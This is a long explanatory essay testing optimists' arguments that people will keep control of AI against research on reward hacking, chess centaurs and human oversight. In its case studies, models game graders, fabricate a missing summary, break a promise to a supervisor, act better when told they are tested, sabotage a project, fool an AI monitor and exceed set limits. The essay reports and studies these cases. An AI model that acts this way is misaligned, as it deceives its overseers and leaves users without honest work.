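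LeCun can also say that the evidence concerns the wrong kind of machine. He does not think today's language models will lead to superintelligence, and wants to replace them with systems that learn how the world works and use that knowledge to plan. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that he expects such systems to have built-in objectives and guardrails that would make them safe by construction. Nobody has built a superintelligence of this kind, so his claim is untested.

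But the coffee example applies more directly to his design than to a chatbot. A person would specify a target state, and the machine would search for the sequence of actions most likely to reach it. If somebody might switch the machine off first, a plan that prevents this will score better, unless a guardrail rules it out. Because the machine is built to find new solutions, the guardrails would have to cover ways of preventing a shutdown that the designers had never thought of.

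## "A smart machine would share our aims and cooperate"

LeCun relies on engineers to build guardrails into future machines. Other optimists thought that a sufficiently intelligent machine would hardly need them, because it would cooperate with people anyway. They gave four different reasons:

- Intelligence leads to good values, so a very intelligent machine will be a good one.
- A clever machine must understand what people mean, so it won't carry out an instruction in a way they would hate.
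- People will teach machines their values along with everything else.
- Cooperation pays, so even a selfish machine will trade with people.

### Would a wiser machine be a better one?

Russell separately answers the common idea that a sufficiently intelligent system will develop the right goals by itself. He draws on the 18th-century philosopher David Hume, who argued that we use reason to work out what is true and how to get what we want, but that reason does not determine what we want. A machine may work out that opening a dam will drown a town, but whether that counts against opening the dam depends on the goals it already has. Learning more facts or thinking faster will not change that.

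A moral realist, who believes some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks, has a good answer to Hume. If moral truths exist, a machine that can prove theorems nobody else could may also discover moral truths people have missed. And some goals seem irrational. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about pain in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony on Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Most people would say his reasoning is faulty, not just that his tastes are unusual. A perfectly rational machine might reject the goal of filling the universe with paper clips as irrational too.

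Philosophers have not settled this dispute. Even if moral truths exist, a realist who argues that a superintelligence would be safe must also show that it would act on the truths it discovers. Some realists think that anyone who really understands that an act is wrong has a motive to avoid it. Others disagree, since people often do things they believe are wrong.

Even a machine that always did the right thing might not leave people in control. If it concluded that farming animals for meat is a terrible wrong, it might stop us without asking. On a smaller scale, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged a project in a test, apparently on moral grounds.

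Today's models offer a limited test of whether better reasoning brings better behaviour. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of openly available models, each consisting of a model and a version of it with further training in reasoning. Specification gaming, which means getting a high score in a way that developers or users did not intend, was between 32% and 170% more frequent in the models with the extra training. Part of the increase reflects ability, because some of the weaker models could not get far enough into a task to cheat.

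They also varied how long a model reasoned before it acted. All six models in this comparison gamed their tasks more often when they reasoned longer, although the difference was within the margin of error for three of them. If longer reasoning led to better values, the models should have gamed their tasks less often.

More encouragingly, *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) quotes the Chinese model GLM-5.3 as reasoning that resisting shutdown is a "pattern that must NOT be reinforced". But people have written a great deal about why AI should not resist shutdown, and the model could have learned this idea from them. Moral convergence remains untested for a superintelligence, and present systems show little sign of it happening by itself.

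### The genie that understands

Pinker and Brooks thought that a machine able to understand what people meant would cooperate with them. They were answering stories in which an AI takes an instruction too literally, such as flooding a town when asked to maintain the water level behind a dam, or putting everyone on a dopamine drip when asked to make people happy. Pinker called such stories "self-refuting", because the AI in them is brilliant enough to rewire brains but too stupid to understand a simple request. He argued that working out what a speaker means is part of intelligence. In Popular Science he joked that only a robot in a television comedy would respond to "Kill the light" by shooting it.

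Brooks (2017) made the same point about society as a whole, arguing that no program could be clever enough to subvert human society "without understanding the ways in which it was causing problems". He also argued that we don't need mathematical proofs that a machine's goals match ours, because people lived alongside horses for thousands of years without proving theorems about them.

People who made this argument were right that capable machines would understand what we mean. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) contrasts language models with an earlier AI that played a boat-racing game called CoastRunners, and had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game represented or how people meant it to be played. Language models can explain which behaviour their developers would object to, and why. They also usually do what people mean. Nobody who used a chatbot in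 2026 would expect it to flood a town because its instructions didn't mention drowning. METR found cheating in only 0.7% of the runs of OpenAI's o3 model on one large set of tasks, though it may have missed some.

But o3 sometimes understood what the user wanted and did something else. METR asked it to write a fast program for a calculation. Its program took the correct answer from the scoring system, which had already computed it, and returned that. It also disabled part of the timing, so the program seemed to take almost no time. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan followed the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time.

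On another task, METR added different instructions to the prompt and ran each version 20 times. Telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference. When the prompt presented the work as helping scientists, with real-world consequences, o3 still cheated in 14 of the 20 runs. METR concedes that this scenario was somewhat contrived and that o3 may have detected this. On a set of hard research tasks, o3 cheated in about 30% of runs, over 43 times the rate on the large set. One possible reason is that o3 could read the whole scoring program in the research tasks.

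People who took METR's tests had a cash incentive to score well, but METR knows of only one who cheated in the way the models did.

Models also behave this way outside programming. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues put models in simulated office jobs, where some sent a customer-feedback link less often to angry customers than to friendly ones, or recorded invalid sales to reach a quota. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had to summarise several articles, one of which was missing. It read the scoring program, saw that only the format affected the score, and made up a summary of the missing article.

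Russell had anticipated this in his answer to Brooks. If the best plan for reaching a goal causes problems for people, the goal must have left out something they value. The machine may be well aware of the problems, but its goal gives it no reason to avoid them.

Loosemore's *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* defends a stronger version of Pinker's argument. He thinks that a machine that behaved like the genie would be logically incoherent at a fundamental level, and that a capable one would probably notice this and modify itself to become more stable, and so probably safer. But a machine will repair a conflict between its goal and its makers' intentions only if it treats the conflict as a fault. o3 could describe the conflict accurately and still cheated.

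### Whose approval?

A study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI for deception, separated what a model thinks its developers want from what it thinks will score well. The two are hard to tell apart in ordinary training because the automatic system that scores the model's answers mostly rewards what the developers want. According to the Chinese technology outlet TMTPost (2026), the researchers made the two conflict.

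Researchers made two copies of a late training version of o3 and trained each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the company's leaders valued honesty, but the grader rewarded finishing the task, even by lying. In the other, the leaders valued finishing the task, and the grader rewarded honesty. The researchers then gave each copy a task that it could finish only by editing a certain file, and required it to promise a supervisor not to edit that file.

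The copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing broke its promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the copy that believed the grader rewarded honesty. A model that cared mainly about its leaders' wishes would have shown the opposite pattern. This is one test of one unfinished model, but it is good evidence that a machine can know what people want and still care more about what earns a high score.

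Pinker and Brooks are easier to defend when the instructions are unclear. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, asked GPT-6 Astra to show "your ability to play chess", and it used a chess engine in all 20 runs. Hoang suspected that a model trained to use tools might reasonably count an engine as part of its ability. When he added a definition of "your own ability" that excluded engines, Astra did not use one in any of five runs. Some apparent cheating is therefore a misunderstanding that better instructions can fix. However, Astra never mentioned the engine in its final reports on the original 20 runs, and a player who sincerely thought engines were allowed would have had no reason to leave it out.

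### "We teach them"

In his 2016 TED talk, *Don't fear superintelligent AI*, Booch gave a different reason for trust. "We don't program them. We teach them," he said. To build a legal assistant, he would teach it a body of law along with "the sense of mercy and justice that is part of that law". He would trust such a machine at least as much as he would a well-trained person.

Years before ChatGPT, Booch accurately described how developers now teach models from examples, and those examples do contain a lot of human morality. But learning from them doesn't determine whether a model will act morally, just as a law student who learns about both mercy and loopholes from the same books could use either.

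Developers can also teach a model to cheat by accident. Suppose a training task gives one point for passing and nothing for failing. An honest attempt passes 10% of the time, and a cheat passes unless the grader catches it. Cheating then scores higher on average if the grader catches fewer than 90% of cheats. If honest attempts passed 95% of the time, cheating would score higher only if the grader caught fewer than 5%. On an impossible task, cheating scores higher unless the grader catches every cheat.

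Training strengthens whatever earns points, so a developer can reward cheating without intending to. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a comparison of two related models from DeepSeek. The model with extra reinforcement learning exploited flaws in its tasks 13.9% of the time, compared with 0.6% for the one without it. The survey calls this suggestive evidence from a single family of models. But Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also found an increase in all four of their pairs, and it was much larger on programming tasks, where much of the training had taken place.

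Developers could penalise cheating, but METR warns that this also rewards any cheating the monitor misses. Better graders avoid that problem, but someone has to find the flaws in the existing ones first. To measure cheating, *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed programming tests so that they contradicted the written instructions. A model can pass such a test only by departing from the instructions, so every pass means it took a shortcut.

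Teaching and instructions have both improved behaviour since Booch's talk. The security researcher Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking puzzles under three sets of instructions. Under the strictest set, which listed forbidden methods and threatened automatic failure, cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. METR had seen a smaller effect with o3, though on different tasks. Eight models still passed some puzzles by cheating, and four cheated more than they had before the warning.

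The differences between companies are even larger. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports tests by the AI safety company Gray Swan in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gamed the scoring in 0.8% of scenarios and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. If intelligence made machines cooperate, models of the same generation should not differ this much. Ability may explain part of the gap, since Flash models are Google's smaller and cheaper ones, but how each company trains its models probably explains more.

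Low cheating rates in tests may also make the best models look better behaved than they are. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When she added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. Some of the improvement may be real, because Fable 5.2 also cheated much less than other models across her wider benchmark. peralice calls the work very tentative.

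Today's cooperative behaviour is therefore largely a product of training, including the human writing that models learn from first. *Foom & Doom 2* observes that language models generally seem nice, especially those built before developers turned to reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. A different kind of training can weaken that niceness, so it was not inevitable. Booch can reply that companies will always train for cooperation because customers dislike a machine that cheats them. That incentive is real, but it works best against cheating that customers notice. The premise that people can teach machines their values has partly held. Teaching clearly works to some extent, but nobody can yet confirm that a model has learned the intended lesson.

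### Trade with a machine that is better at everything

A machine that shared none of our values might still cooperate out of self-interest. The economist David Ricardo showed in 1817 that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. The same reasoning applies to people and machines. Suppose that in an hour each can make either of these amounts:

| | Good A | Good B |
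|---|---|---|
| Machine | 100 | 100 |
| Person | 4 | 1 |

The machine is 25 times as productive as the person in A and 100 times in B. But in the hour she takes to make one B, the person could have made four A, while the machine gives up only one A for each B. She has what economists call a comparative advantage in A, because she gives up less B than the machine does to make each A.

Suppose they agree on a price of half a B for each A. The person spends an hour making 4 A and sells them for 2 B, twice as many as she could have made herself in that hour. The machine makes those 2 B in 72 seconds and receives goods that would have taken it 144 seconds to make, so both gain from the trade without needing any goodwill.

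The arithmetic is correct, and it shows that people would still have something to offer a machine that outdid them at everything. But it also limits what they can earn. The machine will never give more than one B for an A, because it can make an A itself by making one fewer B. The person's hour is therefore worth at most 4 B, or 4% of the 100 B the machine can make in an hour.

She may or may not be able to live on that. If machines make most things very cheaply, 4 B might buy a comfortable life. But food and housing need land and energy, and she would be competing for those with machines and their owners. If an hour's living costs 5 B, she can't support herself by working, even though she is still better off trading than not.

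The example of horses, which Brooks found reassuring, is a reason for concern here. Between 1920 and 1960, the number of horses and mules on American farms fell from about 25 million to about 3 million. Horses could still pull a plough as well as before, but tractors had made most of them cost more to keep than their work was worth, and they had no property, vote or other say in what happened to them.

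Trade might not happen. At the exchange rate most favourable to the machine, a quarter of a B for each A, the machine saves 108 seconds for every hour the person works. If it spends longer than that explaining the job and checking the result, no rate leaves both better off.

Ricardo's reasoning also compares trade only with leaving each other alone, not with theft. Suppose the land and electricity that keep the person alive for an hour could run the machine for an extra five minutes. Taking them would gain the machine 300 seconds, nearly three times the most it could save by trading. A machine that cared only about output would therefore do better to take them if it could do so without being stopped. Booch reassured his audience that a superintelligence would have to "compete for resources with us", but that competition is also a reason for conflict.

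Cooperation among machines doesn't guarantee that they will stay within human limits either. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked together very effectively while breaking the limits people had set for them.

No AI system yet owns property or trades for its own benefit, so whether self-interest would keep one cooperative is untested. Institutions would have to provide the livelihood and control that trade does not. People would need income from something other than their labour, such as shares in the machines or a tax on the machines' output. In the example, a 5% tax would raise 5 B from each hour the machine works, more than the person could earn in an hour at any price. To keep control, people would need property rights that a machine cannot override, courts and police that can enforce those rights against its owners, and the power to stop the machine. The tax depends on these too,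 because a government can collect it only while it can still make the machines' owners pay.

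## "People working with machines will keep the upper hand"

In *Why artificial intelligence isn't a threat to humankind* (2015), Tony Prescott, a cognitive neuroscientist who directed a robotics centre in Sheffield, argued that humans "will always use an improved AI to improve themselves". He wrote that a hostile AI would have to outwit people working with "whatever loyal AI-tech we are able to command", and he expected that combination to beat humans or AI alone.

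The argument is attractive because it gets stronger as the technology improves. Any advance that would make a hostile AI more dangerous also gives its opponents a better tool. People don't need to be smarter than the hostile AI, as long as they make the machines on their side more effective.

Companies and governments make a related promise when they put a human in the loop to keep the final say. This is easy to confuse with the claim that people improve a machine's work, but a person may do that without being able to stop the machine, and someone who can stop it may still make its work worse.

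### Chess after Kasparov

Prescott's main example was chess, where he said the best players were teams of people and programs. The idea owes much to Garry Kasparov, who lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997 while world champion. The next year he tried playing with a computer as his partner. In his 2010 essay *The Chess Master and the Computer*, he describes the aim as "a synthesis of the best of man and machine".

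In 2005 the website Playchess.com held a "freestyle" tournament, open to any combination of people and computers. Several grandmasters entered with powerful machines, but two American amateurs with three computers won because their working method outweighed the other entrants' chess skill and computing power. Los Thunderlads' *Garry Kasparov on the role of computers in the future of chess* quotes Kasparov's explanation that the amateurs were better at "coaching" their computers to look deeply into a position.

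By 2008, seven more of these tournaments had followed. Shoresh and Loewenstein's *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) reports that mixed teams, known as centaurs, consistently came first, although the programs were already stronger than any human. The teams' advantage was probably modest. The University at Buffalo's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* uses a later program to compare 850 freestyle performances with about as many by programs playing alone. Mixed teams produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched the later program's choice of move, but their mistakes were slightly larger on average.

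Prescott's evidence was therefore real, but about seven years old when he used it. The economist Tyler Cowen, who had promoted mixed teams as a model for the future of work, was already having doubts. According to Business Insider, he thought people had helped by ruling out moves not worth analyzing, and that faster programs needed this help less and less.

A 2017 freestyle chess event shows that mixed teams of people and programs had little advantage left over programs alone. *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*, a forum thread by Ozymandias, one of the competitors, gives the standings after about 20 games each. Two entries recorded as programs led with 11.5 points, and three mixed teams were among those just behind with 11. The standings show that human partners no longer won tournaments, but not that they did harm, because most games were drawn.

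A similar change has happened in correspondence chess, where players may use computers and think for days about a move. The Spectator Australia's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) describes the world championship that Jon Edwards won that year after more than two years of play. Edwards won two games and drew 14. One win came from an opponent's clerical error, and the other came against a player who seems to have forfeited nearly all his games. Excluding that player's games, only four of the remaining 120 had a winner, and the magazine counts just one of those as an ordinary win.

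Edwards still thought that people had something to contribute. In *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* (2023), he describes a 2017 game in which he put a bishop where his opponent could trap one of his knights. Chess programs rejected the move for days at a time because it appeared to lose a piece. But four moves later White can sacrifice the bishop and win by force, and the programs confirmed this as soon as Edwards started them from that position. He knew what to look for because he had written a book about that sacrifice.

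It is a good example of a person catching a machine's error, but Edwards doubts it will happen often again. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, he writes that neural-network programs have changed everything, and that strong events now regularly end without a single win. A machine has even taken over the job of deciding which program to trust. Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) describes a DeepMind system that switches between as many as ten chess programs and plays better than AlphaZero, the company's strongest single program of this kind.

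The pseudonymous writer Gwern estimated that teams of humans and machines stayed useful for barely a decade in chess and at most a year in Go. When avturchin (2018) shared the estimate in *Gwern about centaurs*, a reader objected that board games have fixed rules and no hidden information, so they are a poor guide to the rest of life. Gwern replied that Kasparov and Cowen had generalised from chess for as long as the results suited them. Both points are fair, since chess can't show that people will become useless elsewhere but had been the main evidence that they would stay useful.

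### Why the human stopped helping

Shoresh and Loewenstein's experiments suggest why. They built a simulated team from two programs, one trained to play like a strong amateur and one that had learned only from games against itself. When the two chose different moves, a third program, the manager, picked between them. The team played 1,000 games against an outside opponent, scoring 1 for a win and 0.5 for a draw.

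| Who played, or who chose between the partners | Average score |
|---|---|
| Self-taught program alone | 0.35 |
| Human-like program alone | 0.40 |
| Manager that is a very strong chess program | 0.50 |
| Manager trained only to learn which partner to trust | 0.54 |
| Manager that can simulate how the game would continue | 0.80 |

Two partners of similar strength did much better together than either did alone. But the very strong manager would have scored 0.94 by playing its own moves. Despite its strength, it wasn't especially good at deciding which partner to trust. One likely reason is that it judged each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself.

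The researchers then made the self-taught partner stronger. The gain shrank, and when the gap in strength was large enough, neither realistic manager could improve on the stronger partner alone. The manager that could simulate the game still did better, so the weaker partner must sometimes have had the better move, but no manager without that ability could tell when. The experiment involved no humans, which limits what it shows about real teams, though the result fits what happened in chess.

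The same problem affects anyone who checks a machine's work. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of a machine's errors but also wrongly overrules 2% of its correct decisions. If the machine gets 20 decisions in 100 wrong, she corrects 16 of them and spoils 1.6 good ones, which leaves 5.6 errors. If the machine improves until it gets only one in 100 wrong, she corrects 0.8 and spoils about 2, which leaves about 2.2. Her skill hasn't changed, but the machine does better without her once its error rate falls below about 2.4%.

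If a person with a veto over a machine makes the average result worse, that is a reason to remove her only if all errors do equal harm. If a wrong veto wastes an afternoon and a missed error destroys a company's records, she is still worth keeping. But a firm that keeps her will be slower and make more small mistakes than a rival that doesn't, whereas chess players can keep the final say indefinitely because they risk only losing games.

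### Mixed teams outside chess

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues published an analysis that pooled experiments on people working with AI. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. It tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Results were also more promising for creating something, such as text or an image, than for choosing between options. The experiments mostly used systems that are now well out of date, so they are better evidence of the general pattern than of how well people and AI work together in any particular job in 2026.

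In an analysis of 43 clinical trials reported by Knowable Magazine, colonoscopies with AI assistance revealed more polyps than conventional ones. Dividing the work this way helps because the doctor can look again at whatever the program marks, and a false alarm is usually a minor problem. But the trials compare doctors who have AI with doctors who don't. They don't test whether the team does better than the AI alone, which Prescott's claim also requires.

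Two other cases are closer to what he had in mind. In 2023 an amateur Go player, Kellin Pelrine, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a program that normally beats the best professionals. He exploited a weakness that another program had found and that was simple enough for a person to learn. In November 2026 Alpöge and Claude together produced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the Lean and Mathlib communities verified, after Claude had failed to find one alone. People can still add a great deal, at least when they are exceptionally good or know exactly where the machine is weak.

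Forecasting may be at the stage chess had reached in 2005. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on Metaculus, a forecasting platform. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, but if the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. In the second quarter of 2025 the professionals had led by 20 points. The Forecasting Research Institute reached a similar conclusion on a different set of questions in July 2026, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

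The Metaculus comparison set people against bots, so it doesn't show how well a mixed team would do. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, which suggests that they could contribute to a mixed team. But a team of all 274 bots finished 12 points behind the professionals, far worse than the ten best bots, so adding members doesn't always improve a team. If people and bots are now about level, Shoresh and Loewenstein's results suggest that combining them should help most now, though in chess the period when the two were level was short.

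Prescott's argument requires that a person and a machine together will "always" beat a machine alone, but this premise has only partly held. It was true of chess for some years but no longer is, though it is still true of some research.

His conclusion could hold even without it. If the people defending themselves have AI as capable as the hostile one, they may be safe even if they add nothing themselves. Something like this happened in July 2026, when Hugging Face used an openly released model to analyse the attack by OpenAI's agents. But machines would then do most of the defending, and people would be safe only if those machines were "loyal". Anthropic found with Mythos 5 that a model's reasoning can persuade an AI monitor that nothing is wrong, so a human in the loop still has to check whether the defenders' machines are doing their job.

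### Forty heart sounds

A trial published on 13 November 2026 tested how well doctors detect malfunctions in a diagnostic AI. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people to classify recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with its advice. They call all 48 physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. The participants learned that the AI had been 96% accurate when its makers validated it.

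The researchers then deliberately made the AI less accurate. Each person judged the same ten recordings in four blocks, in a different order each time, so the sounds did not get harder. The AI was right 90% of the time in the first block, then 60%, then 50%, and in the last block it was wrong every time. In that block, the picture on the screen also came from a different recording than the sound, as a further clue that something was broken.

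In the first block, the participants got 81% right, which was worse than if they had always accepted the AI's advice. By the last block, they got only 58% right. The AI was always wrong by then and there were only two possible answers, so they overruled it 58% of the time and accepted its wrong answer the other 42%. In the last three blocks, they would have done better without the AI.

Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether anything about it had changed, 18 said it had got worse.

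Half the participants had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's. This did not help, although many people recommend it as a way to keep a reviewer thinking. In the last block, this group got 52% right, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's advice first. The group's unaided answers were as accurate at the end as at the beginning, but the doctors became less confident in them. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the doctors had begun to doubt their own judgment when the AI was at fault.

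The trial was small, and a laboratory test with headphones leaves out the patient, who might have looked ill. A real system would also rarely decline from 90% to nothing within 40 cases, though a slower decline might be harder to spot. A doctor at the end of a night shift would probably do worse. The result shows that an expert with full power to overrule a machine may often fail to do so, but it does not show that doctors can't oversee AI.

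### Automation bias and lost skill

One probable cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Someone who has seen a system give the right answer 500 times has good reason to expect it to be right again, and checking takes effort that is rarely needed. Accepting the answer unchecked is therefore usually sensible, but it lets through the rare errors that the reviewer is there to catch.

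Operators can also lose their skills, though this happens more slowly. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that a machine takes over the routine work and leaves the operator to deal with whatever it can't handle. The operator gets less practice than before but faces only the hardest cases, often at short notice.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi apply this to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (August 2026), a review of earlier research with no new experiment. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", and that agents are much harder to supervise than systems that give a single answer. An agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than anyone can read them, and it keeps asking for permission. If it asks 240 times in an eight-hour day, its user has two minutes for each request if she does nothing else. Users soon stop paying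 close attention to what they approve.

Experienced programmers also take shortcuts. According to research that Mitchell and colleagues cite, they treat an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do and assume code is correct if it passes its tests. The second shortcut is especially risky with models that sometimes pass tests by cheating.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe how bad oversight could make the next system worse. Developers often train and evaluate agents on whether users approve of the results. A tired user approves whatever reads smoothly, so training may favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which make users less careful. Each step is plausible and some have evidence behind them, but nobody has yet shown the whole cycle in a commercial product.

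Their evidence on lost skill is also uneven. One study they rely on found weaker connectivity in the brains of people who wrote essays with a language model, which is little evidence that trained engineers forget how to check code. They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent acts, and that agents are changing too quickly for users to learn their weaknesses. The second reply is stronger, because people need time with a tool to get used to its faults.

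They propose a long list of remedies, including breaks, rotation between tasks, regular practice without AI, and reviewers who gain nothing by approving. They also recommend having people record their own view first, a method that failed in the heart-sound trial three months later. One trial isn't conclusive, but it is a reason not to assume that a sensible remedy works.

Planting known errors in an agent's work seems more promising, because it measures whether the reviewer is paying attention. Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful. A reviewer who approves everything without reading it will be right 99.9% of the time. But if her employer plants 20 errors in a month and she finds only two, the employer will know that she is missing most errors.

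### What the law asks of the overseer

Regulators rely heavily on human review. BMJ Future Health (2026) notes that the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians approve an AI's output before anyone acts on it. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that this approach assumes people will review effectively and consistently, which they don't always do.

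The EU's AI Act goes furthest, requiring that systems it classes as high-risk be overseen by people who can watch for anomalies, interpret the output, and disregard, override or reverse it. These people must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, so the Act's drafters knew about the problem. Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules specify what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether they realistically can do it over many decisions.

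Most global companies do not have to meet these duties until December 2027, according to McClune's November opinion piece, *AI's human in the loop means you* (2026). The Act therefore cannot explain why people are in control in 2026, and nobody knows yet how well its overseers will perform.

McClune adds that the overseer must have competence, training and authority, but that nobody specifies who this person is. In some companies, the overseer is a former employee whom the company let go to pay for AI, then hired back as a contractor to supervise it. She also cites a 404 Media report that several contractors who were supposed to grade answers for OpenAI themselves lost their jobs because they had used AI to do it.

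Formal authority gives a person the right to say no, but to use it they need to see what the machine is doing, understand it, have time to think, and be able to refuse without suffering for it. The volunteer who turned down an AI agent's malicious code in July 2026 met all these conditions, since he was judging one proposal to a project he knew well and had no boss who wanted it accepted. An officer who approves targets from a system that helps strike 1,000 in a day may have the same right but much less chance to use it. Most of the experts in the 2022 canvass who doubted that people would easily be in control by 2035 were worried about this kind of gap between having authority and being able to use it, not about machines seizing power.

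The premise that a human in the loop keeps the final say has therefore partly held. People have mostly kept that authority, but their ability to use it varies widely and probably declines as machines get faster and more reliable.

Some experts would rather stop relying on a person at every step. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes a proposal by a scholar named Price to test medical AI with minimal supervision by clinicians, approve it only if it performs well that way, and then audit random samples of its work. The proposal could also widen access to care, because many patients have no specialist nearby to supervise the AI.

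Audits would easily have caught the fault in the heart-sound trial. When the AI's accuracy fell from 90% to 60%, a check of 100 cases would have found about 40 errors instead of about ten. Most of the doctors, who judged one recording at a time, noticed nothing. But an audit finds the fault after the AI has given its advice. That is acceptable if a hospital can call the patient back, and much less so if an agent has deleted the records or an army has fired the missile.

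## Which habits of reasoning misled, and how the warnings fared

For each argument, the table gives the premise it depends on most, the verdict on that premise, and the habits of reasoning behind it, with the more important habit first.

| Argument | Decisive premise | Verdict | Habits of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A machine cannot outdo its maker | A program knows only what its programmer knows | Failed | Settling the matter by definition or analogy; treating present limits as permanent |
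| It is too far off to matter | Capable AI is too remote for its control to be a question yet | Failed | Treating present limits as permanent; moving from what is prudent to what people will do |
| We can always switch it off | People can stop any AI system when they need to | Partly held; untested for a superintelligence | Assuming a safeguard will be used in time; treating present limits as permanent |
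| We would never allow a dangerous machine | People will refuse to build one or to give it power | Partly held | Moving from what is prudent to what people will do |
| It would be tested and contained first | Tests will reveal a danger before the system can do harm | Partly held | Assuming a safeguard will be used in time; moving from what is prudent to what people will do |
| It will have no wish to take over | AI will not protect itself unless people build in the instinct | Failed | Moving from no bad motive to no harm; settling the matter by definition or analogy |
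| A smart machine would share our aims and cooperate | Understanding what people want is enough to make a machine do it | Failed | Settling the matter by definition or analogy; moving from no bad motive to no harm |
| People working with machines will keep the upper hand | A person and a machine together will always beat a machine alone | Partly held | Treating present limits as permanent; assuming a safeguard will be used in time |

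None of the decisive premises held outright, but some supporting ones did, such as Pinker's point that intelligence does not by itself bring a drive to dominate. Sorting the arguments by habit takes some judgment, and someone could reasonably add that the case for human-machine teams also rests on an analogy with chess. All five habits have also led people to correct predictions.

### Treating present limits as permanent

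Four of the eight arguments rely on this habit. They assume that programs will stay narrow, that capable AI will stay far off, that machines will always need people to run power stations, or that a chess program will always play better with a human partner.

The habit served the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus well. In 1965 he wrote a paper for RAND that compared AI research to alchemy and ridiculed its claims. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) includes it as one of five case studies. Dreyfus correctly predicted that the optimism of the time would fade and that decent chess programs were still a long way off, and he had good reasons, such as the trouble computers would have with ambiguous language.

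Dreyfus was an outsider with no background in AI. Ten years earlier, in the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, the insiders had said they thought ten men working for two months could make a significant advance on problems such as getting machines to use language, form concepts or improve themselves. Their plan was careful, and they knew more about computers than almost anybody. They were wrong, but Armstrong and colleagues conclude that people should have trusted them by any reasonable measure available at the time.

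But Dreyfus went too far when he suggested that computers might be close to the limit of their abilities and that the long-run hope lay in non-digital machines. He had found real obstacles to the methods of 1965, but researchers later found other methods. Present limits are a good guide as long as the methods behind them remain in use, but we cannot tell from the limits how long that will be.

A recent example is *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, Reason's review of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and his colleague Nate Soares. The review argues that language models "have no ability to act in the world", and that AI agents set goals and plan using traditional techniques that people can interpret. In 2026, agents that planned with language models broke into several companies' systems.

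### From "should" to "will"

Three arguments assume that people will act prudently by using a long wait to prepare, refusing to build a dangerous machine, and testing and isolating any machine they do build.

People who expected scientists to show restraint over gene editing were mostly right. Alexander's *Book Review* (2020) of *Human Compatible* notes that Russell used this example against experts who say that nobody can control research. Scientists broadly agreed not to create babies from edited embryos. When the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had done so, other scientists condemned him and a court sent him to prison. His is the only known violation, which is a good record for a technique that many laboratories could use.

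Researchers gave up little by holding back in that case. Few had much to gain from editing a baby, and those who held back could carry on with profitable work on gene editing in adults. A leading AI company that holds back may lose its investors, its best staff and its influence over what its rivals do. It therefore helps to consider who would lose out from restraint before relying on people's prudence.

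### Calculators, jet planes and eagles

Some people have used definitions or analogies to try to settle whether humans will stay in control of AI. They argue that a machine cannot outdo its maker, that it will not want to take over, or that it would cooperate.

Armstrong and colleagues give a good example of how little a definition may prove. The computer scientist Bruce Edmonds showed that no intelligence can outperform every other in all circumstances. A program could still outperform every human in every situation a human would ever meet, even though Edmonds's result seems to rule out a superintelligence. Armstrong and colleagues recommend asking what a claim would prevent from happening, and Kelly's claim that intelligence has no single scale would prevent very little.

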